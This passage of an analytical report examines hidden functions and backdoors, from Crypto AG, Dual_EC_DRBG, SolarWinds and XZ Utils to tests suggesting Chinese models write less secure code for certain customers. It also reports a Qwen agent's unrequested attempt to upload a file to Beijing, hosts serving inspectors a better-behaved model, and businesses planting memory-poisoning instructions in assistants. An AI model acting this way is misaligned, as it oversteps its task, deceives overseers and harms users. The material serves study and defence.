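Other governments have comparable powers, some of them more explicit. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers order a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption, and forbids the company to reveal the order. In early 2025 the government used it to demand access to Apple's encrypted cloud backups. News of the demand leaked, and Apple withdrew the feature from British users instead of building a backdoor. A 2018 Australian law lets the government require a company to build new capabilities, but not a "systemic weakness". In the United States, the FBI obtained a court order in 2016 for Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's phone. Apple fought the order in public,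 and the FBI stopped pursuing it after finding another way to unlock the phone.

The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, lists the safeguards in American, British, Australian and Canadian intelligence law, such as prior authorisation and parliamentary oversight. These make it harder for agencies to secretly use a company against its customers. They protect foreign customers less, because the laws often allow agencies to spy on foreigners. ECIPE's *5G and National Security* argues that a technology vendor has to obey its home country's intelligence orders wherever it sells its products.

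### Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG

The two best-known cases of a state acting as builder are both American, and neither depended on an order issued under a public law.

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, made an informal deal with the American codebreaker William Friedman in the early 1950s. *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) describes how the deal let the US National Security Agency (NSA) decide which customers received machines it could break. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for $5.75 million. The CIA then directed the company's hiring, technology and sales.

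The machines seemed to scramble messages at random, but the NSA had made the encryption weak enough to break, according to Gizmodo Australia. In the 1980s the machines supplied about 40 per cent of the foreign government communications that US intelligence intercepted, and about 90 per cent of those that West Germany intercepted. The Americans read Egypt's messages during the 1978 Camp David peace talks and passed intercepted Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War.

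The secret lasted about 50 years after the purchase, although customers had reasons for suspicion much earlier. Documents released in the 1970s exposed Hagelin's correspondence with an NSA pioneer. According to De Maesschalck (2020) in *US and Germany secretly owned Swiss cryptography company*, Iran's 1992 arrest of a Crypto salesman who didn't know the equipment was rigged led to damaging publicity. The Germans left the arrangement in the early 1990s, but the CIA continued alone. In February 2020 journalists published details from a leaked CIA history. Schneier (2020) commented in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that only the documents were new, since specialists had long known about the rigging. By then the CIA had sold the business, so the exposure did it very little harm, and much of the embarrassment fell on Switzerland.

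Dual_EC_DRBG generates the random numbers that encryption software needs for its secret keys. The NSA developed it, and the US standards agency, NIST, published it in 2006 as one of four approved methods. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a type of curve where multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is extremely hard. At each step, the generator holds a secret number, *s*. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point *s*Q and uses the x-coordinate of *s*P as the next secret number.

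An outsider who sees the output can't calculate later outputs. But whoever supplied the points could have chosen a number *e* and set P = *e*Q. They could then reconstruct *s*Q from the output by trying up to 65,536 values for the missing part, and multiply it by *e*. Since *e*(*s*Q) = *s*(*e*Q) = *s*P, the result reveals the next secret number and every later output.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, but could not tell whether anyone had the number *e*. Evidence of intent came only in 2013, when newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised against using the method and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly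 weakened the product.

In 2012 another attacker exploited the function by replacing the point Q in firewalls made by Juniper, an American company. This allowed the attacker to decrypt traffic, and Juniper did not disclose the problem until December 2015. Bloomberg later reported that the attacker was a group linked to the Chinese government. A backdoor in an AI model has a similar weakness, because anyone who learns the trigger may be able to use it.

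### Getting inside a foreign developer

A state that cannot give orders to a developer can hack its systems or recruit its staff. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports warnings to Congress about Chinese efforts to take American AI technology. Theft and tampering are different aims, and an intruder who can copy a model's weights may not have permission to change them, but a state could use many of the same break-ins and recruits for both.

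A state could look for recruits in an AI developer's foreign offices. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government body, warned that Chinese law may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist Chinese intelligence services. In this way, China could use its legal powers against a foreign developer without the developer's agreement.

The SolarWinds operation is the clearest example of a state tampering with someone else's software. SolarWinds, a Texas company, made a network-monitoring product called Orion. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, was inside the company's network by September 2019. While the company's systems were assembling a new version of Orion, a hidden program replaced one file with an altered copy. The SVR left the stored source code unchanged, since a programmer might have noticed an edit there.

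SolarWinds then digitally signed the result and distributed it as a routine update from March 2020. Around 18,000 customers installed it. The added code waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators, who then broke into only a small fraction of these customers, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

The altered updates went undetected for about nine months. The security company FireEye found them in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. In April 2021 the United States publicly blamed the SVR, imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. Russia denied responsibility.

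XZ Utils is a free data-compression package that many versions of Linux include. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. The next year, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer who ran the project to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer who could publish releases. That made Jia Tan an insider in this report's terms, although the person behind the name had probably sought the position to misuse it.

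In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. Jia Tan had disguised part of the backdoor as test files. About five weeks later, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to the backdoor, and disclosed it on 29 March. The backdoor had mostly reached test versions of Linux, so its author lost more than two years of work before getting much use from it.

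No government has publicly identified that author. Many security researchers suspect a state because few other actors would fund such a slow operation, but this is an inference from the author's patience and skill. If a state was responsible, it has faced no diplomatic consequences.

### Nvidia's chips and location checks

States also accuse each other of hiding functions in the chips that run AI. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia, an American company, about an alleged backdoor in its H20 chip. Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese data centres, to comply with US export controls. The regulator said it had information about the backdoor but published no technical evidence.

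Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* notes that Reber cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption hardware with built-in government access, as a warning. The denial can't settle the matter for a Chinese buyer, because a company that had secretly agreed to help its government would say the same thing.

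American politicians had given China some reason to worry. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require makers of advanced chips to help detect smuggling. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a report that the bill leaves room for later measures, including remote kill switches. The draft would allow smuggling to be detected through inspections of data centres, statements from companies or signals from the chips. In a typical signalling scheme, a chip answers a message from a computer at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that computer.

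The US Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Location checks would make such a ban easier to enforce.

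A location check required by a published law would not be hidden functionality, because buyers would know about it. It would be harder for them to know whether the same mechanism does anything else. Chinese buyers of American equipment would then have the same worry that American officials have about Chinese equipment.

### What holds states back

Banerjee and Aarne think the risk of being identified constrains states, because identification can lead to diplomatic consequences and retaliation. This risk depends on the method. A hidden function in a company's own model casts suspicion on that company and its government, although they can call it a bug. Poisoned documents on the public web may not be traceable to anyone.

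Retaliation for spying has been fairly mild, perhaps because the countries that retaliate also spy. Access to nine federal agencies led to only ten expelled diplomats and a round of sanctions. A state would have to expect a much stronger reaction if its hidden function disabled a power grid or a weapon, because the victim could treat that as an act of war.

Using a hidden function can also destroy it. Israel could detonate its pagers only once, while the CIA could read Crypto AG's traffic for decades because reading a message left no trace the sender could find. Many AI backdoors fall somewhere in between. A coding assistant that inserts security holes leaves the insecure code in the customer's files each time, so a careful state would use it rarely. Banerjee and Aarne note that even rich states have a limited supply of unknown software flaws and may not want to use them on minor targets.

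Lost exports are a larger concern for a state that uses its own companies. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE in American networks. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) argues that the 2017 law itself led other countries to scrutinise Chinese companies and citizens. According to Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026), US civilian agencies must now remove DeepSeek's products, and China has criticised the ban.

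### Would a state risk its AI industry's reputation?

Some people conclude from these losses that China would not put hidden functions in its AI models, but the four precedents suggest that this argument is weaker than it looks. The argument does get some support from the House committees' own findings, which describe open-weight models as part of a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on its technology. One proven backdoor could wreck that strategy.

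| Case | Position of the author | Time hidden | Whose reputation was at risk | Known cost to the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Builder, through secret ownership | About 50 years after the purchase | A Swiss company and Switzerland | Little, since the CIA had already sold the business |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Builder of the standard | 7 years until evidence of intent | NIST and American technology firms | Lost trust and a withdrawn standard |
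| SolarWinds | Intruder | About 9 months | An American company | Sanctions and ten expelled diplomats |
| XZ Utils | Insider, possibly for a state | About 5 weeks | A volunteer project | Over two years of work |

In most of these cases, whoever hid the function was risking somebody else's reputation. The exception is Dual_EC_DRBG, where the NSA went ahead despite the risk to the standing of its own country's standards agency and technology industry. An intelligence agency gets the benefit of a hidden function while exporters suffer most of the harm, so a government may not weigh the two as carefully as the argument requires.

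The commercial damage was also hard to predict. After Snowden's disclosures, which covered much more than this standard, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, forecast that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in sales over three years. Those companies went on to dominate the world market. Huawei lost access to several countries' networks without public proof that it had built in a backdoor for Beijing. If distrust depends more on relations between governments than on evidence, a company benefits less than it should from keeping backdoors out of its products. China's AI firms would still have a lot to lose in countries that have not taken sides.

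Four cases are a small and skewed sample. They leave out hidden functions that nobody has found and times when a state considered hiding one but decided against it.

AI may also change a state's risk of being caught. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so the developer can't withdraw the evidence, and a researcher with better tools could find a backdoor years after the model's release. This gives a state good reason not to put a hidden function in a model that millions of people download. The deterrent is much weaker for a model that runs only on the provider's computers, because the provider could serve one customer an altered version and delete it afterwards.

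A state's concern for its own industry would not stop it from tampering with a foreign company's model and might even encourage it to. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, Chinese AI and software companies gain market share after an American company discovers that its coding assistant is compromised.

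## Do Chinese models carry hidden functions? What the tests show

Between November 2025 and October 2026, four companies published tests that could have exposed a hidden function in Chinese models. Three found that a model wrote less secure code when the prompt named certain customers, such as a US government agency or a group that the Chinese government opposes. The fourth found that a model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. None of the tests shows that anybody planted the behaviour, and side effects of ordinary training explain most of the results at least as well as deliberate planting does.

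Many products outside China already depend on Chinese models. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* puts their share of downloads from Hugging Face at 41 per cent in the year before March 2026. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) lists Airbnb and the coding company Cursor among the American companies that use them. Airbnb runs its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cursor built its own model on Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

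### Less secure code for certain customers

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek R1 on 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's own app could affect the results. An opening sentence told the model that it was an assistant that generates code, and usually added a customer unrelated to the task, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. CrowdStrike used 121 versions of this sentence and sent every prompt five times, which made 30,250 prompts for each model it tested.

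A second language model graded the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike checked this model against a person's grades for 85 of the answers and found it 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

When no customer was named, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about 8 percentage points. Mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned there, also made the code significantly less secure. CrowdStrike also tested customers based in the United States, but doesn't include them in its examples of affected customers.

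Some of the flaws were obvious. Code for the Tibetan financial institution contained secret values in plain view and wasn't valid PHP, the programming language the task required. In a follow-up test, R1 built a complete web application for a Uyghur group but left out any check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated this test several times and found severe flaws every time. Versions for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

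Booz Allen, a contractor that works mainly for the US government, compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), gives the number of trials as more than 2,800, while the technical appendix counts 3,389. Only 1,016 of those 3,389 trials yielded code that the company scored for vulnerabilities, because the models refused many of the requests.

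The main comparison was between a prompt that named no customer and one that named a US federal agency. Naming the agency raised the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by 130 per cent, DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 20 per cent and MiniMax M2.5's by 5 per cent. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 per cent.

Booz Allen found that standard security scanners missed many of the flaws. It saw no model insert a backdoor into the code, and says "we do not have proof" that the flaws are intentional. All four Chinese models also refused some work for US agencies on subjects sensitive in China, such as an app for Chinese whistleblowers. Booz Allen writes that they refused the China-related version of such tasks "in all cases" and accepted a matching version about Russia. This seems inconsistent with its own chart, where no model's average refusal rate is above 80 per cent. An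 open refusal is not hidden functionality, because the customer can see it.

Hirundo, which sells a service for removing unwanted behaviour from models, ran a narrower and more realistic test in October 2026. It repeatedly asked a small, 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, changing only the customer's name. Users could sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo then ran each application and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public test of code security, so a flaw counted only if an attack worked.

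Luria, writing for Hirundo, reports that an application for a US defence contractor was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than one for a Chinese defence contractor. Applications for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. Even when Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code, the American contractor's applications were 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer.

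### How much of this could be chance

According to *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026), attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the American contractor's applications and 59 per cent of the Chinese contractor's. The 19 per cent is the relative difference between these rates (70/59 ≈ 1.19). The absolute difference is 11 percentage points, and most of both contractors' applications were hackable.

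Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, so two groups of applications would differ somewhat even if the customer's name had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. They also try to collect enough data for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. For rates of 70 and 59 per cent, the number of applications needed in each group is roughly

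(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.59 × 0.41) ÷ 0.11² ≈ 290

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary between applications, and 0.11 is the gap.

Hirundo built 190 applications for each contractor. If all of them count towards the rates, the experiment had about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The observed gap passes the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, since chance alone would produce one as large in about 1 in 40 experiments. But the data fit any true gap between roughly 1 and 21 points. Hirundo also highlights three gaps, which raises the odds that at least one would pass by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by three, and this result would then narrowly fail.

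The comparison with the added security instruction is weaker still, because it used only 70 applications for the American contractor and 140 for neutral customers. With rates near 60 per cent, groups of that size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap only if it is about 20 points or more.

| Test | Comparison | Outputs in each group | Needed for an 80 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, DeepSeek R1 | 19% with no customer, 27.2% for a control system in Tibet | 250 | About 410 |
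| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | 59% for a Chinese contractor, 70% for an American one | 190 | About 290 |
| Booz Allen, Qwen3-Coder | Score 130% higher for a US federal agency | Not published | Impossible to calculate without the underlying scores |

These calculations treat every output as independent, which is only approximately true because CrowdStrike collected repeated answers to the same 50 tasks. CrowdStrike also compared 120 named customers with its baseline, so about six would pass the 5 per cent test by chance even if the names had no effect. But chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, because the names that made R1's code worse were ones that Chinese censors care about, and CrowdStrike tried each with many types of customer.

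Booz Allen's figure is the largest and the hardest to assess. The company scored 1,016 outputs, which is about 200 per model, or seven or eight for each of the 27 opening sentences if spread evenly. It repeated its key tests up to 15 times, and an effect of 130 per cent could be detected in a sample that small. But it publishes no margin of error, and a few bad outputs can double a score that starts low.

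All of Hirundo's evidence about security also comes from one type of application, and more data of the same kind would not fix that. Qwen3-Coder might treat the two contractors alike when it writes a different application, such as a payroll system.

### The attempted upload to Beijing

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, published its finding on 26 October 2026. It had been testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight Alibaba model, on a set of security analysis tasks that Microsoft designed. One task was to write a rule that detects malicious programs downloaded with curl, a common tool for transferring files.

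According to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the model instead listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the computer had, and read the network settings. It then used curl to try to upload a short test string to a storage location at Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, although it had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere ran the test on an isolated computer, which blocked the upload.

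Cohere's rate for the behaviour was fewer than one call in 100,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), and the same prompt produced a normal rule when Cohere ran it again. Cohere has pointed out that, at that rate, a company whose agents take ten million steps a week could still see up to 100 such attempts.

To test whether the destination was a fluke, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its earlier output and an unfinished network command, and had it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 per cent of cases, the model wrote an internal address where cloud servers can get login credentials. The most common other destination was an Alibaba Cloud server.

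Critics objected that this follow-up practically prompted the model for a network address. KIberblick adds that the 64 addresses the model produced also included Amazon and Microsoft servers. The critics are right that having the model complete a half-written command can't show how often it would start one. Cohere correctly replies that the original attempt happened without any such prompting, but that attempt is the only recorded incident.

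That incident would be a strange way to steal data. The command contained only the test string and none of the information the model had just gathered, according to *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026). When Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, checked the storage location, Alibaba's service returned a message that the location did not exist, although it might have existed during the test.

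Several developers suggested that the model was trying out the activity its rule was meant to detect, which a programmer writing such a rule might well do. This explanation fits only loosely, because the rule concerned downloading and running a file, while the model attempted an upload.

A habit learned in training explains the behaviour better. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated computer systems and reward them for completing tasks. If Alibaba's simulations often stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to put files there by default. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, recounts a TechCrunch report in which researchers favoured this explanation. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that intent was really difficult to determine, and that Cohere had seen its own models pick up strange habits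 in such simulations.

If a trigger in the prompt had activated a backdoor, Qwen's upload would probably have recurred when Cohere repeated the prompt, but it did not. When Syros and colleagues planted a command in a coding agent, it ran in most trials that contained the trigger. An attacker could make a function activate at random so that it is harder for testers to find, but would then have little control over whose data it sent.

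### What the US government tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published an evaluation in September 2025 comparing three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their work. When testers used a common trick for getting around safety rules, the same model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

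Those are good reasons for a company to be careful with the models, but they are not evidence of a hidden function. The political slant is openly visible. Anyone can exploit an agent that follows a stranger's instructions, so that weakness gives the Chinese government no special access. The weakness could exist simply because DeepSeek spent less on safety training than its American competitors.

CAISI's responsibilities include looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign models. Its DeepSeek evaluation did not report testing whether code quality changes with the customer, which CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo measured.

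### The testers' interests and the missing replies

Each of the four companies could profit from distrust of Chinese models. CrowdStrike sells security products. Booz Allen's report recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure, and promotes the company's own testing services. Hirundo offers an altered Qwen3-Coder that it says no longer has the flaw. Cohere competes with Alibaba, sells to governments, and used its post to call for rules on where models come from. It also plans to buy AISLE, whose work on backdoors in coding models supports the same concerns.

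These interests seem to have affected how the results were presented, though they don't make the measurements wrong. All three coding studies lead with a relative increase (50, 130 and 19 per cent), which sounds larger than a difference of 8 or 11 percentage points. Luria describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors", although CrowdStrike thought deliberate training unlikely and Booz Allen said it had no proof of intent. Nick Frosst of Cohere said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). One blocked upload by one model is weak evidence for a claim about Qwen models in general.

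Outsiders can check some of this work. Cohere released the model's output and a script after critics complained, and Hirundo used a public test on a model that anyone can download. Booz Allen published its customer descriptions but removed the names of companies, agencies and weapons from many prompts, so nobody else can run those prompts exactly as Booz Allen did.

As of 1 November 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Hirundo's experiment. Hirundo's experiment is a partial check on Booz Allen's, since both found that a Qwen3-Coder model wrote less secure code for an American customer. But the two experiments used different measures and comparisons, and the gap was much smaller in Hirundo's stricter test.

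Franzen had received no comment from Alibaba when reporting Cohere's finding, and The Register's questions also went unanswered. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek seems to have published a detailed reply to the coding studies. On 15 November, Owen (2026), in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters*, still described any explanation for the upload as a guess. Companies ignore journalists for many reasons, so the silence reveals little, but it leaves the public without the training records that could explain the results.

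### Five explanations for worse code

Chance is one of five explanations for the coding results. More than one may be true, and they may differ between models.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A planted function | A flaw that somebody can exploit, appearing reliably for valuable targets and rarely for others |
| A side effect of censorship training | Worse code for subjects that China censors, with larger gaps in models that refuse more often |
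| Associations in the training data | Similar gaps in models from other countries that learned from similar text |
| Prompt wording | Changes in quality whenever the prompt gains detail, even if the detail is not political |
| Chance | Gaps that shrink or vanish when someone repeats the test |

The flaws in R1's code don't look like a spy's work. Code that isn't valid PHP fails as soon as the customer runs it, so the customer throws it away and an attacker gains nothing. An administrator's page that opens without a password is useful to an attacker but easy to notice. In Hirundo's test, Qwen3-Coder left 59 per cent of the Chinese defence contractor's applications open to attack. If a Chinese intelligence agency had planted this function, it would have gained a modest advantage against American contractors while giving its own country's contractors code that was nearly as bad.

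Someone may still have planted it. A careful attacker might prefer a small increase in ordinary mistakes because it is hard to detect and easy to deny. Booz Allen did find flaws that scanners missed. An extra 11 in every 100 could be enough for an attacker who wants access to many companies.

Censorship training is the most convincing explanation for R1's results. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, which could then have affected its code. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after writing a complete plan for the work in its reasoning. CrowdStrike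 had added no filter, so these refusals came from the model's weights. R1's training had therefore given it a particular response to that name.

The same explanation works less well for American customers, since Chinese rules don't forbid helping a US agency build an ordinary admin page. Kimi K2.5's results also weaken it. The model refused politically sensitive requests and cited Chinese law in its reasoning, but its code was no worse for a US agency. If censorship training always damaged code, Kimi's code should have been worse too.

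Booz Allen's records suggest another possible cause. When asked for air-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 referred to a rule against helping with military work, considered refusing, and then wrote unusually buggy code. The rule applied to any country's military, so a model with such a rule might write worse code for defence contractors in general, without any bias against the United States. Such a rule can't explain Hirundo's result, though, because both customers in that test were defence contractors.

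Researchers would have to run the same prompts on many models from outside China to see whether associations in the training data are responsible. Booz Allen tested only one such model, and that model's code improved. CrowdStrike tested several but published only the baseline rates of two. CrowdStrike also found R1's pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. So a model trained on another model's ordinary-looking answers may acquire the tendency without anyone intending it.

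Claude's 18 per cent improvement is also evidence that prompt wording affects code security. Telling a model that it works for a federal agency changes the security of its code even when the model is American, perhaps because text about government software often mentions security standards. Booz Allen's neutral prompt has no customer, so its comparison changes several things at once. The company also ran prompts for a Chinese government agency, which would have separated the effect of nationality from that of working for a government, but its published charts leave them out. Hirundo's comparison of two defence contractors is better designed because the prompts differ only in nationality.

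Hirundo says it has proved that the vulnerability is in the weights. It altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model built working applications as often as the original. Censorship training would explain this result well, but the result doesn't rule out the other explanations. A planted function and an innocent association would both be in the weights, and retraining might disrupt either. If luck had enlarged the original gaps, they would probably have shrunk in a second round of tests anyway. Retraining another copy by the same amount on material unrelated to China would show whether the choice of material mattered.

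### Why behaviour doesn't establish intent

These tests all measure what a model does, but a behavior only counts as hidden functionality if someone intended it. Even if a larger sample proved that Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for Americans, Alibaba's engineers might not have intended it or even known about it. Researchers had the same problem proving intent with Dual_EC_DRBG until leaked documents provided evidence.

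Some behaviour would be much more incriminating than anything in these four studies. For example, a coding model might produce the same unusual flaw whenever it saw one company's name, write sound code for that company's competitors, and leave a hole that only the holder of a secret key could use. Ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce that combination.

Evidence from inside the developer would be better still. Training examples that pair American customers with insecure code would point to a planted function, but investigators would still need to establish who put them there, since an intruder could have poisoned Alibaba's data as easily as an American company's. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their models' weights but not their full training data, so outsiders can repeat the coding tests but cannot look for such examples.

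## Companies and their competitors

Companies build most AI products, so they have more opportunities to hide functions than states do. A company can hide a function in its own product to make money or deceive a regulator. It can plant influence in a product that a rival or partner makes. It can also secretly give worse answers to a rival that is copying its model.

### Deceiving regulators and customers

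The best-documented precedent is Volkswagen, which from 2008 sold diesel cars in the United States whose engine software could recognise an official emissions test. In the laboratory, the wheels turn on rollers while nobody moves the steering wheel. The software checked the steering, the speed and how long the engine had been running, and when these matched a test, it ran the pollution controls in full. On the road it cut the controls back, which put less strain on the exhaust system, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

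The official emissions test could never have exposed Volkswagen's cheating software. In 2013 a non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid researchers at West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

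Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion in one American settlement, which Banerjee and Aarne cite, and the total cost passed €30 billion. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States, and American and German courts sentenced several employees to prison.

An AI company that hosts its own model could cheat on tests more easily than Volkswagen did. Volkswagen had to guess from sensor readings whether a car was being tested, while a host knows which account each request comes from. It could therefore serve an inspector a better-behaved model than other customers get.

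The ride-hailing company Uber has done something close to hiding a function in an AI product. From about 2014, it used a program called Greyball to identify city officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. Greyball identified them partly by their payment cards and where they opened the app. The app then showed these officials cars that did not exist. The New York Times revealed the program in 2017 after current and former employees described it.

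A milder case involved an AI model. In April 2025 Meta entered Llama 4 Maverick in a public chatbot ranking, using a version tuned for conversation. People assumed it was the version Meta had released. Meta had labelled it experimental, so the concealment was partial at most, but the ranking's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

### Planting influence in someone else's assistant

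In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that businesses were hiding instructions for AI assistants behind buttons on their websites. A typical button offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request, which includes an instruction to remember the business as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An assistant with a memory feature may store the instruction and apply it weeks later, when the visitor asks for advice on a purchase.

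Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. Free tools generate the links, so a marketing department needs no technical skill. The researchers counted attempts, which doesn't show how often an assistant followed the prompts. Microsoft has added protections to its Copilot assistant.

This is a weak form of hidden functionality because the instruction affects only one user's assistant, and a user who checks the assistant's stored memories can delete it. But the user doesn't know that the later recommendation was planted, and biased advice about a lender or a medicine could do real damage.

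There is no well-known confirmed case of one AI company planting a backdoor in another's model, and Banerjee and Aarne's list of likely attackers doesn't include rival companies. A victim might not have found such a backdoor, or might have kept quiet about it. Even so, the incentives look weak. An employee who bribes someone at a rival's laboratory risks prison, and customers who abandon the rival may go to a third company. Publishing an unflattering test of a rival's model, as Cohere did with Alibaba's, is legal and much cheaper.

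### Distillation

A company has a stronger reason to interfere with a rival that is copying its model. One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Developers routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. American developers forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models, and they don't offer their best models in China.

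In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale since late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They said the companies sent millions of requests to the models, often through resellers called "transfer stations" that disguise where a request comes from. MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

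The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) support this better for some companies than for others. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or about 1 per cent. These figures include only the exchanges that Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may have taken much more from other companies' models.

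The agencies advise American developers to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make the copied material less valuable. That wording could cover anything from a vaguer explanation to a wrong answer. A developer that followed the advice would be adding a hidden function to its own product. The function would activate whenever the developer suspected distillation, without the customer knowing.

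### What developers have disclosed

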